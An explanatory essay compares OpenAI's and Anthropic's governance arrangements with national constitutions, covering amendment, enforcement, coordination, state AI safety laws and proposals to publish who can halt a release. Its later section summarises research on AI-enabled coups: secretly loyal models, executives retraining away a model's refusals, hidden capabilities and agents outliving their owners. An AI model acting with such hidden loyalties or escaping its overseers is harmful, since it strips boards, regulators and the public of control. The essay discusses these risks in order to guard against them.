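When Mark Zuckerberg first described the idea behind Meta's Oversight Board in 2018, he compared it to a supreme court. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents are more like a national constitution than Meta's are, because they determine who can remove the people in charge and how to change that rule, but they differ from a constitution in most other respects.

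### Feature by feature

| Question | A public example | An AI company's version |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed to it? | Elected conventions in the states ratified the US Constitution | Anthropic's directors and stockholders approved its certificate of incorporation |
| Can the public read it? | Anyone can read the clause on removing a president | OpenAI has not published the contract that lets its Safety and Security Committee block a release |
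| What does an amendment take? | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress, then three-quarters of the states | Before Anthropic's listing, 85% of the votes and 75% of the board could change the Trust's rights |
| Who interprets it? | The Supreme Court decides whether a president has exceeded his powers | OpenAI Group's board decides whether its own directors count as independent |
| Who may complain? | A prisoner can ask a judge whether the government may lawfully hold them | People harmed by an AI model can't sue the directors for neglecting the mission |
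| Are powers separated? | A member of Congress can't hold a post in the president's administration | Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board |
| Who carries out a ruling against the leader? | Officials who mostly work for the president | Courts and police who don't work for the chief executive, but also staff who do |

The public examples are poor models of consent. Women and enslaved people had no say in ratifying the US Constitution, and nobody alive today voted on it. Anthropic's investors, who could read a prospectus and decide not to buy, consented more freely than most citizens do, but they also hoped to profit. Nobody sought the consent of the people who would suffer if one of the company's models caused a disaster.

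The amendment thresholds look similar, but the voters are very different. A US constitutional amendment needs approval in 38 separate states, so any 13 can block it, and the process usually gives opponents months or years to organize. Stockholders, who all own part of the same business, can approve a change to a trust on a single day.

The rules on who may complain differ less than they appear to in the table. US federal courts also turn away people whose only grievance is that the government broke the Constitution, because plaintiffs must show an injury of their own. But citizens who lose in court can still vote against the government, while the public cannot vote on OpenAI's directors or Anthropic's trustees.

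OpenAI's arrangements fall furthest short of public constitutions in how rules are interpreted and powers are separated. Anthropic's come closer because its trustees do not sit on the board, but a dispute between the trustees and the founders would reach a neutral judge only if someone sued.

### Why powerful people obey a constitution

In July 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over recordings of his conversations about the Watergate scandal. The judges had no police force, and the officials who normally carry out court orders worked for Nixon. He gave up the recordings anyway, because Congress would probably have removed him if he had refused. Once the recordings were public, leaders of his own party told him he had lost the Senate's support, and he resigned 16 days after the ruling.

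Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why powerful people accept rules that stand in their way. Courts can enforce the rules only if presidents with soldiers and money have some reason to obey judges. James Madison, who did much to design the US Constitution, feared that written rights would be mere "parchment barriers" against a determined majority. He proposed giving power to people whose own interests would lead them to defend the rules.

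According to Levinson, this works only if the people who receive the power have such interests and their opponents cannot easily take the power away. Madison never properly explained why opponents would be unable to do so. A majority strong enough to ignore a right could presumably also abolish the institution that protects it.

Levinson describes a well-known English example studied by the scholars Douglass North and Barry Weingast. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament took control of the crown's finances. The king could no longer repudiate debts at will, so lenders accepted lower interest rates and the government could borrow more. An AI company's founders might similarly hope that researchers and customers will trust the company more if its leaders can't do whatever they like. But Levinson notes that the explanation of the English case is incomplete without a reason for Parliament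 to side with the lenders.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a weakness on one of the two conditions. Investors can't easily abolish the OpenAI Foundation's powers, but most of the people who exercise them also have duties to the company. Anthropic's trustees have no stake in its profits, but the founders may be able to change the Trust if other stockholders support them.

### The problem of acting together

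*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats limits on government as a coordination problem among citizens. Officials respect the limits only when doing so is in their own interest, which depends largely on whether they expect citizens to resist together.

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, describe the choice each citizen faces when a leader breaks the rules. Citizens do best if they all confront the leader and somewhat worse if they all give in, but a citizen who resists alone and fails does worst. Someone who doesn't know what the others will do therefore has a strong reason to keep quiet.

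A little algebra shows why expectations matter so much. Suppose a person gains *b* by joining a successful protest and loses *c* by joining a failed one, compared with keeping quiet. If *p* is the chance that enough others join, protesting makes sense when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or when

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If a failed protest would hurt a person four times as much as a successful one would benefit them, protesting is worthwhile only if they are more than 80% sure of success. If the harm falls to a quarter of the benefit, the threshold drops to 20%. In 2023 Microsoft's job offers reduced what OpenAI's employees stood to lose if their protest failed, and the near-unanimous letter raised each signatory's estimate of the chance of success.

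A written constitution can also raise *p*. Citizens often disagree about whether a leader has gone too far. With a clear rule, such as a two-term limit, everyone can see at once that the leader has broken it, and each person can expect others to object. Elkins and colleagues argue that the text matters because it helps people coordinate, and that it works best when people respect and understand it. A leader who expects resistance may obey without a confrontation.

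Besides reducing public trust a little, secrecy therefore makes it harder for an AI company's employees to defend its rules. If OpenAI released a model without an approval that its contract with the Safety and Security Committee required, most employees would have no way to know, so they couldn't rally to defend the requirement. Anthropic's employees could more easily recognize an attack on the Trust's right to elect directors, because the company's public certificate of incorporation contains that right.

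Chafetz, in *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, objects that Levinson's account leaves out morality. People may obey a constitution partly because they feel obliged to accept the community's judgment of the public good. This is plausible, and it matters at companies whose researchers joined because they cared about safety. Some of them might defend a trust even against their own interests. But people with moral commitments still need to agree on what the rules require. In 2023, OpenAI's employees may well have believed they were defending the company's mission when they demanded the resignation of the board that was legally responsible for protecting it.

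### How long national constitutions last

Most constitutions don't last long. Elkins and colleagues counted 792 constitutional systems in independent states from 1789 to 2006. By the end of that period, countries had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force. They estimate that more than half of constitutions last less than 20 years, and their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median lifespan at 19 years. The Dominican Republic alone had gone through 29 constitutions since 1844.

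Constitutions have lasted longer in some places. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones found that 95 constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada had lasted 43 years on average. A few very old documents, such as the American one, raise that mean, so it isn't directly comparable with the worldwide midpoint of 19 years. Still, it suggests that the worldwide figure understates how long a constitution can last in a rich, stable democracy.

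Private arrangements have not done badly by these standards. The independent board at Ben & Jerry's kept its power for 25 years, longer than most national constitutions last. OpenAI's 2019 structure lasted six years. Two companies are weak evidence, but a founder who wants a check to last for decades is attempting something most countries have failed to do.

Elkins and colleagues trace most constitutional deaths to a leader who wants more power than the constitution allows, often during a war or another crisis. The leader can obey the constitution, change it lawfully, or discard it. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have prevented President Getúlio Vargas's reelection in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and replaced it with one that gave him more power and more time in office.

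A document that is easy to amend gives an ambitious leader less reason to discard it. In one dataset of national constitutions, flexible ones last longer, as do those that involved the public in drafting or approval. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reported that Ginsburg and Melton credited easy amendment for the survival of Norway's constitution, then 200 years old. Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years. Norway's foreign ministry wholly funded the program that published their paper. The US Constitution is an exception because it has lasted even though a small group wrote it and it is very hard to amend. American judges have kept it usable by reinterpreting it.

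This evidence gives some support to Anthropic's stockholder override. If investors had no lawful way to correct the trustees, they might look for an unlawful one, or force a change by withholding money. But a document can survive while the limits in it disappear. Elkins and colleagues measure whether a constitution is still formally in force, and they acknowledge that some stop working before that ends. By that measure, a trust would count as a success for flexibility even if its founder had lawfully amended it until it could no longer remove him. A check on a leader depends less on how easy it is to amend than on whether the leader can control the amendments.

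### What private documents have in their favor

Levinson, like Elkins and colleagues, stresses that a constitution lacks the outside guarantor that a contract has. A customer can ask a court to make a supplier pay for breaking a contract, but no higher state stands ready to punish a government that breaks its constitution.

AI companies' governing documents fall on the contract side of that line. If Anthropic's chief executive refused to seat a director the Trust had elected, a Delaware judge could order him to do so and punish him for contempt if he disobeyed. Unlike Nixon, he would have no authority over the officials who enforced the order.

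Public constitutions are stronger than these arrangements in only some ways. A constitution has many more potential defenders and usually gives them a public text to defend. A well-drafted share right needs far fewer defenders because one determined holder can sue to enforce it, although a court cannot make researchers work for a new chief executive.

State enforcement itself depends on cooperation. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that people can uphold law by acting together, even without a central enforcer. Delaware's judges can restrain a chief executive because police, banks and other companies would treat the judges' orders as binding. A private document depends on the same cooperation, and it would lose most of its force against anyone powerful enough to disregard the state.

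### What changes if AI replaces the staff

Company employees limit their leaders in ways that aren't written into any governing document. A chief executive who wanted to use an unreleased model for private purposes would normally need engineers to remove its safeguards and security staff to grant access. Any of them could refuse or warn the board. In 2023 OpenAI's employees used their collective power to bring a chief executive back, but they could also have used it against him.

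AI may make that cooperation less necessary. Companies use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else has them, often to speed up AI research, and Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a few people could accumulate power this way without outsiders noticing. In 2024, AI wrote more than a quarter of Google's new code. By October 2026, it wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, although about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. If that percentage falls, the laboratory's leaders will depend on fewer people.

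Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought. Anyone seizing a country by force has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many attempts have failed because those people refused. AI systems that could replace them might obey the leader of a government, an army or an AI company without question. A developer could also train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, or a small group could keep the most powerful capabilities to itself.

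The report recommends that AI developers:

- forbid their systems to help with a coup, and test whether the systems comply;
- check models, training data and code for secret loyalties;
- build security that even senior executives can't get around;
- tell others what their models can do and how the company uses its computing power;
- give several independent parties access to powerful capabilities, so that no small group has them alone.

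Stix and colleagues propose that companies set rules on who may use advanced internal systems and for what. A technical team would monitor that use, and a separate board would oversee the decisions. They also recommend sharing safety information with selected employees and government agencies.

Anthropic has adopted a version of the rule against helping with coups. Its published principles for its Claude models, which it calls a constitution, say the models should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The stated reason is that such attempts have historically needed many people's help, and their refusal served as a check. The models are supposed to refuse as those people might have.

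However, a leader who controls the training could remove this refusal. Anthropic's principles and Microsoft's draft code of conduct both forbid models to resist shutdown, and most safety researchers would want that rule. A model can follow it and still decline a task, but a leader could then shut that model down and train one that obeys. The protection therefore depends mainly on whether other people would learn of the retraining and be able to stop it, which is why the report recommends security measures that bind executives too.

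Sharing powerful capabilities also creates risks. Each additional organization that receives a hacking capability, for example, could misuse it or have it stolen. Sharing with a few vetted bodies, such as a legislature's technical staff and independent evaluators, would reduce that danger but leave a fairly small group in control of the capabilities.

The head of an AI company would need much less to escape the board than to take over a country. AI that could run the company's research and keep inconvenient information from the directors might be enough. Skeptics can reasonably doubt that a takeover is possible, because chief executives don't command armies, and a government that still controlled its police could arrest them or cut off their electricity. A takeover would require far more capable AI than today's and probably a good deal of automation in the armed forces.

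Automation could also help a board. If AI did most of the work, directors would have less to fear from a walkout like the one OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023, and they could dismiss a chief executive and keep the company running. They would still need someone to cut off the former chief executive's access to the models and computers. A company that expects to automate much of its staff should decide in advance who will do that on the board's orders, and make sure the chief executive can't override those orders.

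### State laws that back company promises

Private rules sometimes become public law. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks examined one another through a clearing house and could expel a member that failed, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues recount in *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Oversight under statute later replaced this arrangement. American states have similarly begun to turn AI companies' voluntary safety policies into legal requirements.

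California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty. Companies must also report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days.

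The law gives a published safety policy legal force. A company can still rewrite the policy and abandon a promise, but it has to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, which makes it harder to do so quietly.

The framework must also describe the internal governance practices that put it into effect. OpenAI could strengthen its Safety and Security Committee by stating in the framework that no model may launch without the committee's approval. If managers launched one anyway, California's attorney general could seek a penalty without relying on the unpublished contract. But companies have little reason to commit to such precise rules voluntarily.

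SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused in them. Directors could then learn of a problem that the chief executive had kept from them.

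New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers developers with revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline could matter to an outside overseer, because a report after two weeks may come too late to affect a release.

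Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could discover that a company has a good framework but doesn't follow it, which a trustee or state official is unlikely to learn by reading the framework.

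The fines are tiny for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might hurt more, especially if it led customers or directors to act. The three laws can provide evidence to a board, a trust or a nonprofit, but none of them changes who can remove an executive.

### Publishing who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to start with two steps that need no new law. Each company would publish a map showing who can stop a training run or a release and who can override them. Before acting on each important decision, it would also record the person responsible, the evidence, any objections, and whether the company could still reverse the decision.

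The public would see only a summary, while an independent supervisor would read the full record, including the names of employees who had objected. This would let a junior researcher disagree without risking their career. The named person would be responsible for a poor process, such as ignoring a warning without giving a reason, but not for every bad outcome.

Under one proposed test, a useful answer to the question of who can say no must include a named person, a date, and a number that others can check. It must also identify a power to stop that someone has used or tested, or admit that nobody has. This is a good test because a company can't pass it by describing its values.

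OpenAI could come close to passing, since it can name Zico Kolter, the date his committee gained its authority and the two delays the committee formally requested. But the number of delays became public only because of a lawsuit, and nobody outside the company knows who could have overruled him. Anthropic can name its trustees and the directors they elected. It could also state whether the Trust has ever tried to remove a director.

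According to the paper, no laboratory has yet described who outside the company can stop anything. That seems too harsh on OpenAI, since its committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release. The claim is stronger if it means someone fully independent, because three of the committee's five members also sit on the company's board.

They are also unimpressed by Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which the company modeled on bank supervision. A bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for pay and can move from questions to warnings to orders, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend. Evaluators who can only inspect and publish can't take that last step. Even supervisors with these powers may not use them. The Swiss regulator expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed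 in 2023.

Decision records have practical problems too. Lawyers may advise managers to write as little as possible, because plaintiffs could later obtain the files. Ilya Sutskever sent his memo about Altman in a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and a formal record would probably have made him even more cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues also acknowledge that a map of who holds power shows outsiders whom to pressure. Too much personal blame can make people choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption.

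None of these problems seems serious enough to justify keeping the map itself secret. Publishing it would take little effort and reveal nothing about how to build or attack a model. It would also address the coordination problem, because employees, directors and officials would all know whose approval a decision needed and could tell when someone had acted without it.

The same applies to AI agents, which carry out standing instructions and can keep running after the person who set them up has left. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every agent have a named owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date. With a register of these details, an AI company's board that had just dismissed its chief executive could find and shut down every agent still following that person's instructions.
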